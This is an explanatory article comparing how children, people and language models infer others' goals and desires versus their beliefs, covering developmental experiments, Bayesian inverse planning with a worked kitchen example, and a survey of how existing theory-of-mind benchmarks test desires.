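# Inferring goals and desires versus inferring beliefs in language models

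## What beliefs, desires and goals are

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to test for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. A tester can ask a model what a person believes or what a person wants. People tend to infer both at once without noticing, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

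### One scene, five terms

Suppose a woman comes into a kitchen, walks past an apple in plain view on the counter, and opens a closed cabinet. Someone watching can infer that she probably doesn't want an apple, because she walked past one. She went to the cabinet and not the fridge, so she probably thinks that what she wants, say a packet of crisps, is or might be in there.

A belief is what an agent (anyone or anything that acts) takes to be true. It may be false. The woman may believe there are crisps in the cabinet when somebody finished them last night. A desire is what an agent wants to be the case, whether or not the agent acts on it. The woman may want crisps, a new kitchen and an end to the rain, but only her desire for crisps explains why she opens the cabinet. A goal is the particular outcome that an agent is now acting to bring about, which here is having the crisps in her hand.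 An intention is narrower than a goal, because it is a settled plan to take a certain action as a means to the goal, such as opening this door. If the cabinet is empty, she can drop that intention, keep the goal and try the next cabinet.

A preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes, which may include how strongly it favours each one, and it holds across situations. Observers can easily mistake a goal for a preference. The woman may nearly always prefer apples to crisps and be fetching crisps today because a guest asked for them, so one trip to the cabinet is not enough evidence that she prefers crisps. Psychologists' fuller lists of mental states, one of which has seven kinds, also include emotions, perceptions and knowledge (roughly, a true belief with good grounds, such as having watched the crisps go in). Explanations of what people do rely mostly on beliefs and desires.

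Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by what ought to change when the mental state and the world don't match. Suppose a woman wants crisps and believes there are some in the cabinet. If there are none, her belief was wrong and she should revise it. Her desire was not wrong, and she has no reason to give it up just because the crisps aren't there. To remove that mismatch, she has to change the world, perhaps by going to the shop. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, and commonly credit it to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and later work by John Searle.

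People act on desires and beliefs together. A woman has no reason to open a cabinet for crisps unless she both wants some and thinks there may be some inside. *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person opening a window. She thinks more oxygen in the room would be good (a desire) and that opening the window will let some in (a belief). Together these lead her to form an intention, which she then acts on. An observer has to reason backwards from the action to the intention, and from there to the desire and belief.

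Inferring beliefs and desires from an action is harder than predicting the action from them, because many pairs of belief and desire lead to the same action. The woman at the cabinet may want crisps, or a plate, and think the cabinet contains what she wants. She may think the crisps are probably in the fridge but try the cabinet first because it is nearer. She may even want an apple, if she thinks the one on the counter is made of wax. Almost any desire can explain almost any action, given a strange enough belief. Inverse planning is a method of choosing among such pairs by working out which goals and beliefs would make the observed actions sensible.

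### The Sally-Anne test

The best-known test of theory of mind avoids this problem by telling the child nearly everything. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Sally comes back and wants her chocolate. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

The right answer is the basket. This is a false-belief test, a story in which the correct answer depends on a character believing something untrue. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first such test in 1983, and Sally and Anne are the characters of a later version. The false belief lets the experimenter tell whether a child is following Sally's belief or reporting the facts. If Anne had left the chocolate alone, a child could say "in the basket" because Sally thinks it is there, or just because it is there. Once Anne has moved it, the child will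 say "basket" if they follow Sally's belief and "box" if they report the facts.

Children under about four consistently say that Sally will look in the box, while somewhat older children consistently say the basket. Researchers have found the same change in many countries, though it happens a little earlier in some than in others. The test is cheap to run and easy to score. Experimenters usually add control questions (where did Sally put the chocolate, and where is it now?) to distinguish children who have lost track of the story from those who have followed it but still wrongly predict where Sally will look.

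To test whether someone can infer desires, a tester can give Sally a desire that differs from that of the person taking the test. Because a desire cannot be false, the tester cannot contrast it with the facts, as they could with a belief.

### Which children understand first

Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, used raw broccoli and goldfish crackers to test whether young children could infer what another person wanted. They tested 81 children of about 14 months and 78 of about 18 months. Each child first tried both foods, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted each food in front of the child, making a happy face and saying "Mmm!" for one and making a disgusted face and saying "Eww!" for the other. She acted as if she liked the crackers for half of the children and the broccoli for the rest. Then she held out her hand midway between a bowl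 of each food and asked, "Can you give me some?" She didn't look or point at either bowl, so the child had to infer what she wanted from her earlier reactions.

In Repacholi and Gopnik's study, a woman smiled at one food and showed dislike for another. Among the children who then gave her food, 54% of the 14-month-olds and 73% of the 18-month-olds chose the one she had smiled at. The difference came almost entirely from children whose tastes differed from hers. In that group, 87% of the 14-month-olds gave her crackers after she had shown that she disliked them, compared with 31% of the 18-month-olds. Repacholi and Gopnik concluded that the younger children assumed everyone wanted what they wanted, and that the older ones had learned otherwise. A later paper, *The Child as Econometrician*, turns this explanation into a formal model of rational inference, in which a child uses conflicts between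 people's desires as evidence that tastes differ.

The 87% comes from only eight children, seven of whom gave crackers. Most of the 14-month-olds (68%) never handed over any food, including 81% of those who saw the experimenter enjoy broccoli. The figure for the 18-month-olds comes from 26 children, but mainly the older half succeeded. Those under about 18 months and a week chose wrongly half the time, as they would by guessing, while those above that age did so only 8% of the time. A child might also have offered the broccoli just to see the experimenter smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik doubt this because the toddlers found the disgusted face funnier and the younger children would have had the same motive.

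Infants respond to goals much earlier than this. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes an experiment by Woodward in which infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new position, as if the toy mattered to them rather than the path of the arm. The effect was weaker at five months, and it disappeared when a mechanical grasper did the reaching.

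Children learn to reason about beliefs later than about desires. In 1990, Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley compared the two in two-year-olds, using simple stories. In some stories the character wanted something different from what the child wanted, and in others the character wanted the same thing but had a different idea of where it was. Steglich-Petersen and Michael report in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning* that 85% of the children got all three desire stories right, and 45% got all three belief stories right.

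In 2004, Wellman and David Liu turned comparisons of this kind into a graded scale for preschool children. In the diverse-desires task, the child says which of two snacks she likes, hears that a character likes the other one, and predicts which the character will pick. In the diverse-beliefs task, the child guesses where a missing animal is hiding, hears that its owner thinks it is somewhere else, and predicts where the owner will look. The child never finds out who is right, whereas in the false-belief task she knows the truth. Children pass diverse desires first, then diverse beliefs, then a task about whether a character knows something at all, and finally false beliefs, typically at around four. Studies of several hundred children in North America and Europe have found the same order. In China, children pass the knowledge task before diverse beliefs, but desires still come first. A child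 can therefore accept that someone thinks differently well before she can accept that someone will act on a belief the child knows is wrong.

### Why desires come first

Psychologists disagree about what the order means. Wanting may be a simpler idea than believing, or young children may have both ideas but find the tasks that test belief harder.

Alan Leslie and others take the latter view. Most everyday beliefs are true, so it is sensible to assume by default that other people believe what we do. In a false-belief story this default gives the wrong answer, and the child has to suppress it to answer correctly. That takes self-control, which three-year-olds lack. Steglich-Petersen and Michael object that Wellman and Woolley's two-year-olds successfully set aside their own desires. Leslie's explanation still works if children learn to hold back their own desires earlier than their own beliefs,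 but that difference would then need explaining.

If the task is the obstacle, children should show an understanding of belief much sooner when the task is easier. From 2005 onwards, several laboratories seemed to confirm this by measuring where infants looked instead of asking them questions. They reported sensitivity to false beliefs in the second year of life or even earlier. That evidence has since become weaker. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original authors, repeated one of the best-known of these experiments with 160 two-year-olds. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the character's action. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that two-year-olds have the idea of a false belief, but it doesn't prove that they lack it, because a child who doesn't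 anticipate any action gives no evidence either way.

Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler dispute the claim that children understand desires before beliefs. They doubt that toddlers fully understand desires, which requires seeing that something can be good from one person's point of view and bad from another's. A toddler who hands an adult broccoli may only have grasped that broccoli is good for grown-ups and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas. On their account, children come to fully understand desires at about four, when they also come to understand beliefs, because both require the same grasp of points of view.

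Schünemann and colleagues tested the claim with desires that only the person who has them would consider good. Sixty-one German children, aged between two and a half and nearly five, met a puppet named Tom, who said that a toy monkey should do something nasty, such as tear up another puppet's painting. The monkey put the painting on a shelf instead, and the experimenter asked what Tom had wanted. Of the 31 younger children, 21 answered every usable question of this kind correctly, while only 6 passed two ordinary false-belief tests. The older children showed no such difference. Perner and Roessler's account predicts that nasty desires should be about as hard to understand as false beliefs, but the younger children found them easier.

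Repeating Tom's words cannot fully explain the younger children's correct answers, because children under four fail when an experimenter puts a false belief in the same kind of sentence ("she thinks that...") and asks them to repeat it. A stronger objection is that Tom more or less told the children the answer, whereas in the false-belief test they had to work out what the character thought. On balance the evidence favours the view that children understand desires before beliefs, though the size of the gap depends on which tasks one compares.

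Some psychologists think children understand desires before beliefs because the two states have a different logic. A belief is true or false as soon as someone holds it, so anyone who attributes one must check it against the facts, whereas a desire can be fulfilled later. Steglich-Petersen and Michael reply that the same reasoning could equally make desires harder to attribute, since attributing an unfulfilled desire requires imagining a state of affairs that does not yet exist. Others point to experience, because small children quarrel over what to do far more than over what is true. That is plausible, but it does not easily explain why the order of development hardly varies when children's experience varies a good deal.

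Steglich-Petersen and Michael's own explanation is that understanding desires is useful by itself, while understanding beliefs is not. If a boy sees a girl reach for a closed cookie jar, and he knows that she wants cookies and that the jar contains some, he can predict what she will do without considering her beliefs. People in the same room mostly agree about what is in it, so this shortcut usually works. It fails when somebody has moved the cookies without her knowing, which is the situation in the Sally-Anne test. Attributing a belief to someone and assuming that they share one's own desire fails much more often, because people in the same room want different things. This seems the best of the explanations. It does not require desire to be the simpler concept, and Steglich-Petersen and Michael note that it is compatible with the others. It also predicts that adults under time pressure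 should neglect other people's beliefs more often than their desires.

### Why a language model need not follow the same order

All of these explanations depend on something about being a small child. A toddler has to set aside her own craving for crackers, which a language model doesn't have. She has also watched the chocolate go into the box, while a model has only sentences about the box and what Sally saw. The model may still be biased toward the true location, but there is no reason to expect the bias to be as strong. A child can manage without a notion of belief because she is in the same room as the people she is watching, but a model reading a story is not in a room with anyone. Children also hear and argue about wanting long before they can read, whereas models learn from text written largely by adults, including many accounts of the Sally-Anne test that give the answer.

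The tasks also differ in whether the desire has to be inferred. In nearly all of the children's experiments, someone shows or states the desire, as when the experimenter smiles at the broccoli or Tom says what the monkey should do. The child only has to remember the desire and apply it. The woman in the kitchen says nothing and makes no face, so an observer has to infer what she wants from where she walks and which doors she opens. Children's success with diverse desires doesn't show how hard that inference is. For a model, it could be harder than a false-belief story, and the only way to find out is to ask about goals and beliefs in the same scenes.

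## How to calculate a goal from a series of actions

To ask about goals and beliefs in the same scenes, a tester must know the correct answers. In the Sally-Anne story, the answer follows from what Sally saw. When a woman walks through a kitchen, her goal is not certain, but the tester can use inverse planning to calculate how probable each goal is. Inverse planning starts with a theory of how someone with a certain goal and certain beliefs would act, and works backwards from what the person did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* that people make sense of one another's actions in much the same way.

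### From a goal and a belief to an action

The forward model is the theory of how people act. It begins with the state of the world, which is where everything is, including the woman. For example, there might be an apple on the counter and a bottle of wine in a closed cabinet. Her observation is the part of the state she can see from where she stands. She combines it with what she already thought to form a belief, which the model represents as a set of probabilities, such as a 50% chance that there is wine in the cabinet. Given this belief and her goal, she chooses an action, such as walking to the cabinet. The action changes the state, even if it only changes her location. She then observes something new, and the cycle repeats.

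Computer scientists call a model of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means the agent cannot see everything, and "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) represents questions from several theory-of-mind tests with the same five variables (state, observation, belief, goal and action), adding or dropping some where necessary.

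This model allows for false beliefs because the cabinet's actual contents don't affect the woman's choice until she looks inside. If she thinks an empty cabinet contains wine, she will walk to it as readily as if it did.

The model also needs a rule for how reliably people choose the best action. The usual rule is:

P(a | g, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

The left side is the probability that an agent with goal g and belief b takes action a. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. Q(a) is the value of the action to the agent, which is her expected gain from it minus the effort it takes. β sets how consistently she picks the best action. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, she chooses at random when β is 0, takes the better option 73% of the time when β is 1, and takes it 92% of the time when β is 2.5. She always has some chance of picking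 a worse action, so no single action completely rules out a goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) applies the same rule to people stacking lettered blocks into words, and values each move by the estimated effort of the shortest route to the goal that begins with it.

### From the action back to the goal

An observer can see the state and the action but has to infer the goal and the belief. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the answer for a single action:

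P(g, b | s, a) = P(a | g, b) × P(b | s) × P(g) ÷ P(a | s)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the woman has goal g and belief b, given the state s and her action a. On the right:

- P(a | g, b) is the likelihood, the probability that she would act this way if she had that goal and that belief. It comes from the forward model.
- P(b | s) is the probability that she has that belief before anyone sees her act, considering what she could see.
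- P(g) is the probability that she has that goal before anyone sees her act.
- P(a | s) is the overall probability of the action. It is the sum of the other three terms multiplied together, over every pair of goal and belief, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

For a series of n actions, the observer multiplies the likelihoods together and lets the belief change at each step:

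P(g, b₀…bₙ | s₁…sₙ, a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × ∏ᵢ [P(bᵢ | bᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) × P(aᵢ | g, bᵢ)]

Here b₀ is what she believed at the start, and sᵢ, bᵢ and aᵢ are the state, her belief and her action at step i. The ∏ means that the observer multiplies together the bracketed terms for all the steps. The first term in the bracket describes how her belief changes when she sees something new. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same formula for people searching simulated homes.

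To find the probability of a goal by itself, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. Zhang and colleagues do this for every mental state that a question doesn't ask about. The observer also needs a list of possible goals, which could be very long. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* notes that computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem by naming the candidates. With two options, the tester only has to work out which is more probable, so P(a | s) cancels out. Jin and colleagues write two-option questions in which neither option is certain but the correct one is clearly more likely.

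### A worked example

Suppose an apple is in plain view on the counter. There may also be a bottle of wine in a closed cabinet, but the woman hasn't seen one. The observer thinks she wants either the apple or wine, with equal probability. She walks to the cabinet.

If she wants the apple, she goes to the cabinet with probability 0.1, since she could have just picked the apple up. If she wants wine, she goes to the cabinet with probability 0.9 if she thinks the wine is there and 0.1 if she doesn't. The observer doesn't know which she believes, so it gives each belief a probability of 0.5. There are four pairs of goal and belief to compare.

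| Goal | Does she believe there is wine in the cabinet? | Probability before she acts | Likelihood of walking to the cabinet | The two multiplied | Probability after she acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Apple | No | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Wine | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Wine | No | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing each by 0.3 gives the last column. Adding the two rows for wine gives a probability of 0.83 that she wants wine.

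This result assumes she noticed the apple. Suppose instead there is a 0.3 chance that she didn't. An apple-seeker who hasn't seen the apple on the counter has good reason to look in cabinets, so say she opens this one with probability 0.5. The likelihood for an apple-seeker is now 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.22. For a wine-seeker it is still 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that she wants wine falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.22), or about 0.69.

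She did the same thing in both versions. The observer changed only an assumption about what she saw, and therefore about what she believed. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) includes a similar allowance in its model of people's judgments, a small chance that an agent fails to notice something in view. Of the few values tried, a probability of 0.1 fitted best.

Wine is still the better answer at 0.69, so the correct answer to a two-option question stays the same here, but it can change when one goal is more common than the other. Suppose that people in this house want apples 70% of the time and wine 30%. If the woman certainly noticed the apple, the probability that she wants wine is 0.68. If there is a 0.3 chance that she missed it, the probability falls to 0.49, and "apple" narrowly becomes the correct answer. A tester who wants a dependable answer therefore has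 to make clear in the scene what the person saw, or choose scenes in which it doesn't matter.

### How goals and beliefs trade off

The table also shows how the inference changes when the observer learns one of the two mental states from another source. If a friend mentions that the woman thinks there is wine in the cabinet, the probability that she wants wine rises to 0.9. If the friend says she thinks there is none, the probability drops to 0.5, its value before she moved, so her walk to the cabinet is no evidence about her goal.

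Knowing her goal can likewise help the observer infer her belief. If the observer knows that she wants wine, the probability that she believes it is in the cabinet is 0.9. If the observer knows she wants the apple, that probability stays at 0.5, because her belief about the wine did not affect where she went. An observer therefore cannot infer a belief from an action without assuming something about the goal, or a goal without assuming something about the belief.

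Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a student called Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been nearly sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. Both explanations fit because a strong desire can make up for a weak belief, and vice versa. The second becomes more plausible if he turns up at midnight on a Saturday, when hardly anyone would expect a library to be open. If he is already carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and have come to use the night drop box.

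### What a second action adds

A longer series of actions can reduce this uncertainty. In the first version of the example, the woman certainly noticed the apple. She now opens the cabinet, sees a bottle of wine, and closes the door without taking it. She knows the wine is there, so her earlier belief no longer affects what she does. Suppose someone who wants wine would leave it with probability 0.05, and someone who wants an apple would leave it with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by the earlier products gives 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for wine and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the apple. The probability that she wants wine falls from 0.83 to 0.22.

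Jin and colleagues give a similar case, using likelihoods from a language model. A woman named Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it again. The question is whether she is trying to get a salmon or a plate. Opening the oven made the plate a more likely goal, since there was one inside, but if she wanted it, she should have taken it before closing the door. With both actions included, the evidence favours the salmon by 1.32 to 1.

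In another of their examples, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains no water glass. Assuming she wants a water glass, this action is 1.82 times as likely if she believes there is one inside as if she believes there isn't, so the best answer is that she has a false belief. The ratio in the worked example was 9 to 1. With equal starting probabilities, a ratio of 1.82 gives the better answer a probability of only 0.65, and 1.32 gives it 0.57, so the calculation can pick the right option and still leave considerable doubt about it.

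### Whether people reach the same conclusions

A calculated answer is a sensible standard for a test only if people agree with it. The first careful comparisons of calculated answers with people's judgments used the simplest case, in which the agent knows where everything is, so the observer can leave beliefs out of the formula. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. The maze had a wall in the middle, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

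When the wall was solid, a dot that went around it could equally well have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap that led more directly to B, and the dot still went around, people thought B was a less likely goal. The dot moved the same way in both cases, but in the second it had not taken a more direct route to B. Inverse planning uses this kind of evidence to infer goals.

A model in which the dot kept one goal throughout had a correlation of 0.82 with the viewers' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and around 0 is none. A model in which the dot occasionally changed goals reached 0.97. But a simple rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96, because in most scenes the last movement does point to the goal. The rule failed in scenes where the latest steps led equally to A and B. Viewers who had watched the dot go around the gap still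 rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the model predicted, while the rule rated the two about equal. A language model could likewise score well on a goal test made up of ordinary scenes by naming whatever the person is walking towards.

Strange routes also have more than one explanation. The dot may be careless, it may have changed its mind, or it may have had an errand on the way. By imagining enough errands, an observer can explain any route perfectly. An observer who uses Bayes' rule is less likely to do this if they give complicated goals lower starting probabilities than simple ones. In another experiment by Baker and colleagues, 23 people saw a dot make detours on its way to a goal and then predicted its path from a new starting point. They became more confident that it had an errand when it passed through the same out-of-the-way spot from several different places. Their predictions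 had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for errands, and essentially no correlation with those of the model with one fixed goal.

### The food-truck experiments

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) infers beliefs as well as desires. In its scenes, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the near spot from his door, but a building hides the far one.

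In one scene the Korean truck is in the near spot. The student walks past it and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They inferred his desire for Mexican food even though the Mexican truck never appears in the scene. By the end his goal is the Korean truck, although he prefers the Mexican one.

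The researchers made 78 scenes by varying the trucks present, the shape of the buildings, the starting point and the route. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and his initial belief about what was in the far spot (the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing). The researchers compared these ratings with those of the full inverse-planning model and three simpler models. They fitted each model's parameters on some scenes and tested it on others. The correlations below are for 73 of the scenes.

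| Model | How it differs from the full model | Agreement on desires | Agreement on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | Walking takes no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | Uses only the direction of movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

As expected, TrueBelief fails on beliefs, since it cannot represent a mistaken one. But its score on desires also drops, from 0.91 to 0.72. If the student always knows where the trucks are, he has no sensible reason to walk around the building and come back, so the model gets his desires wrong as well as his beliefs. People's actual judgments thus show the same trade-off as the worked example. NoCost also does worse on both, because it treats walking as effortless, which makes a long walk weak evidence of what someone wants.

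MotionHeuristic is harder to rule out. It predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about the student's mind. But it needed ten separately adjusted weights, its predictions fell into two clusters where people's ratings were spread out, and it was the worst of the four models at predicting desire ratings. The case for the full model depends on it predicting both beliefs and desires well.

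The higher figure for desires, 0.91, comes mostly from getting seven broad patterns right. The scenes fall into seven types, according to which trucks were present and what the student did. Desire ratings differed between the types but hardly at all within them. Once the researchers took the type into account, the model's predictions for individual scenes added almost no information about the desire ratings. Belief ratings also changed with small differences in the layout, and the model had some success in predicting those changes. Predicting them was harder, which may explain part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.78.

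In 2011, Baker and colleagues reported almost the same gap, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The two papers describe the same design and number of participants and seem to share their data, so this is not independent confirmation. The 2011 paper suggests that desires are easier to read because actions often point directly to them. A woman who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. This explanation seems right when the glass is in plain sight, but it is less clearly right when she opens a closed cabinet, because her hand then points to the door and not to the thing she wants. All these correlations measure whether a model agrees with people, not whether people are more often correct about desires than about beliefs.

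In a second experiment in the 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues told people what the agent wanted and asked them to work out what he had seen. Three food carts were in three spots that the participants could not see into. The participants knew that the agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scene, he looked at the north spot, went far enough to see the west spot, and then returned to the north. He would not have come back for C without checking everywhere else, so B must be in the north. He also didn't look in the east for A, so he must have found A closed in the west, which leaves C in the east. Most of the 176 participants reached this conclusion. Over all the scenes, the full model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91, while none of the simpler models did better than 0.63.

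### When people do not act sensibly

All these calculations assume that people are nearly rational, meaning that they usually choose actions that make sense given what they want and believe. In five of the 78 food-truck scenes, the student went the long way around a building to check the far spot when a shorter way was open, which no desire or belief in the model could make sensible. Such scenes accounted for most of the model's largest disagreements with people when Baker and colleagues included them in 2011. The 2017 analysis left out the five scenes, so its correlations cover the other 73 and apply only to a student who chooses sensible routes.

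A tester can allow for carelessness by lowering β, which makes every action weaker evidence, as though the person were slightly random all the time. But people's mistakes are often not random. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, and then can't open the next. A perfect planner would have collected more keys first. An observer who expects near-perfect planning would count the wasted key as evidence that the agent doesn't want the blue gem, although the agent wasted the key because it wanted that gem.

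Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the limits of planning into the forward model. The simulated agent looks ahead only up to a limit, which is drawn at random each time it plans. It carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer then looks for the goal that would lead such an agent to act as it did, including its mistakes. This let them identify the gem even when the agent could no longer reach it. Their method was also more accurate than an earlier one that assumed random errors, and it often needed far less computation because the observer didn't have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

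*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also allows for mistakes in the goal and the action. An agent may confuse the outcome it wants with a similar one, or do something it didn't intend. A cook, for example, might take down the salt when she wants sugar, or knock over a glass while reaching for a plate. Allowing for each kind of mistake makes the model more realistic, but it also gives the observer another way to explain the same action. If the cook may have confused the two jars, her holding the salt is weaker evidence that she wants it.

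Baker and colleagues raise the possibility in the 2017 paper that people also overestimate how rational others are. If so, a model could closely match human judgments while both are wrong about what someone wanted. The risk is probably small when people are walking to get food, which most of us plan fairly well, and greater where people often choose badly. A tester can avoid it by using simulated people who act sensibly and whose goals are on record. The calculated goal will then usually match the true one, but a good score is only evidence that a language model can interpret people who act sensibly.

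## Whether existing tests ask about desires

Researchers who review theory-of-mind tests for language models often conclude that the tests concentrate on beliefs and neglect other mental states, including desires. Anyone can check this by counting tests, but the result depends on what counts as a desire and on whether the test-taker must infer the desire or only read it.

### Tests for children

Most such counts use the Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS) taxonomy, which psychologists published in 2020 after reviewing tests for children under six. They found 220 measures in 830 studies and sorted them into seven categories: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm and white lies. An extra group holds tests that mix several categories.

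The psychologists found 49 measures of belief, 26 of desire and 16 of intention. The gap is wider when counted by studies, as 627 of the 830 tested beliefs, 178 tested desires and 36 tested intentions, with some counted more than once. Much of the difference comes from two kinds of false-belief test. In 396 studies, children had to say where someone would look for an object that had moved, as in the Sally-Anne test. In 414, they had to say what someone would expect to find in a familiar container, such as a sweet box that really holds pencils.

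Studies of desire also concentrate on one question. Of the 178 studies, 130 tested whether a child understands that people can want different things, as in Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment with broccoli and crackers. Only one asked children to explain why someone had acted against their own stated desire.

The children's test most similar to watching a woman search a kitchen is in the intentions category. A child watches an adult try and fail to do something with an object, then gets a turn with it. If the child does what the adult was trying to do instead of just copying her movements, the child has inferred her goal from a failed action. Only 12 of the 830 studies used this method.

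The review probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Its search terms included "false belief" and "belief attribution", but the only one for desires was the unusual phrase "desires reasoning". The review also excluded early abilities that it classed as forerunners of theory of mind. This search could easily miss experiments on how infants understand goals, such as Woodward's with the reaching hand. Even so, biased search terms are unlikely to account for a difference of three and a half to one.

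### Tests for language models

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) sorted 21 benchmarks into the ATOMS categories. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 13, most of them newer and based on written stories. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared its own benchmark with 11 earlier ones. The table gives the number of benchmarks that each paper marked as covering a category. The counts are not independent because the papers' lists overlap.

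| Who classified the benchmarks | Total | Belief | Desire | Intention | Desire or intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 21 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | 13 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Tong and colleagues | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Desire has a low count in every row, but Ma and colleagues found slightly more benchmarks for intention than for belief. They describe the field as preoccupied with both.

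ATOMS has no category for goals, so a question about a goal has to be classified under desires or intentions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues chose intentions for MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, two tests that use videos of simulated homes. If they had chosen desires, they would have counted six tests for desire instead of four. Neither choice is clearly right. The question in a household video is what the person hopes to get by opening a cabinet, which is closer to a desire than to an intention, but the person is also acting on it.

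Researchers also disagree about individual benchmarks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues classify SimpleToM as covering desires and OpenToM as covering intentions, but Tong and colleagues do not classify either one that way. So few benchmarks are counted as covering desires or intentions that one or two such decisions noticeably change the totals.

Two of the four desire benchmarks in Ma and colleagues' list, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT, contain no language. In both, a computer sees simple figures moving in a simulated world and has to judge what they are likely to do, given the goals or preferences they have shown. These tests require a system to infer desires from actions, but their designers did not make them for language models.

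### Mentioning a desire without testing it

A mark in the desire column can also mean just that the stories mention desires. Chen, Jiang and colleagues mark four benchmarks, including BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues released in 2023. Gandhi's team had a language model write the stories by filling in a template. In one story, a barista named Noor wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk for a customer. She fills a jug with oat milk, but a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in only some versions of the story.

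BigToM has three kinds of question, which require the model to infer Noor's belief about the milk from what she saw, predict her next action from what she saw, or infer her belief from what she does. The model never has to infer what she wants, because the story's opening lines state it.

Noor's desire still affects the answer. Her steaming the milk is evidence that she thinks it is oat milk only because we know she wants oat milk. The same reasoning lets us infer what the woman in the kitchen believes about the cabinet when we know she wants wine. A tester could test desire inference instead by deleting the sentence about oat milk, making it clear that Noor saw the swap, and asking which milk she wants when she steams what is in the jug. BigToM's template contains everything needed for such a question.

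SimpleToM has a similar gap. In one of its stories, a shopper picks up a can of crisps and walks to the till, and the reader knows the crisps are mouldy. The model has to say whether she is aware of the mould, what she will do next, and whether her action is reasonable. All three questions depend on her wanting crisps she can eat, but the model can take that desire for granted.

Leaving these two aside, only NegotiationToM and ToMBench, of the 13 benchmarks in the 2025 survey, have questions aimed at desires. NegotiationToM uses conversations in which two campers bargain over food, water and firewood, and the model has to work out which each camper wants most. This requires inferring an unknown desire, but the evidence is what the campers say, and a good negotiator may not say what she wants.

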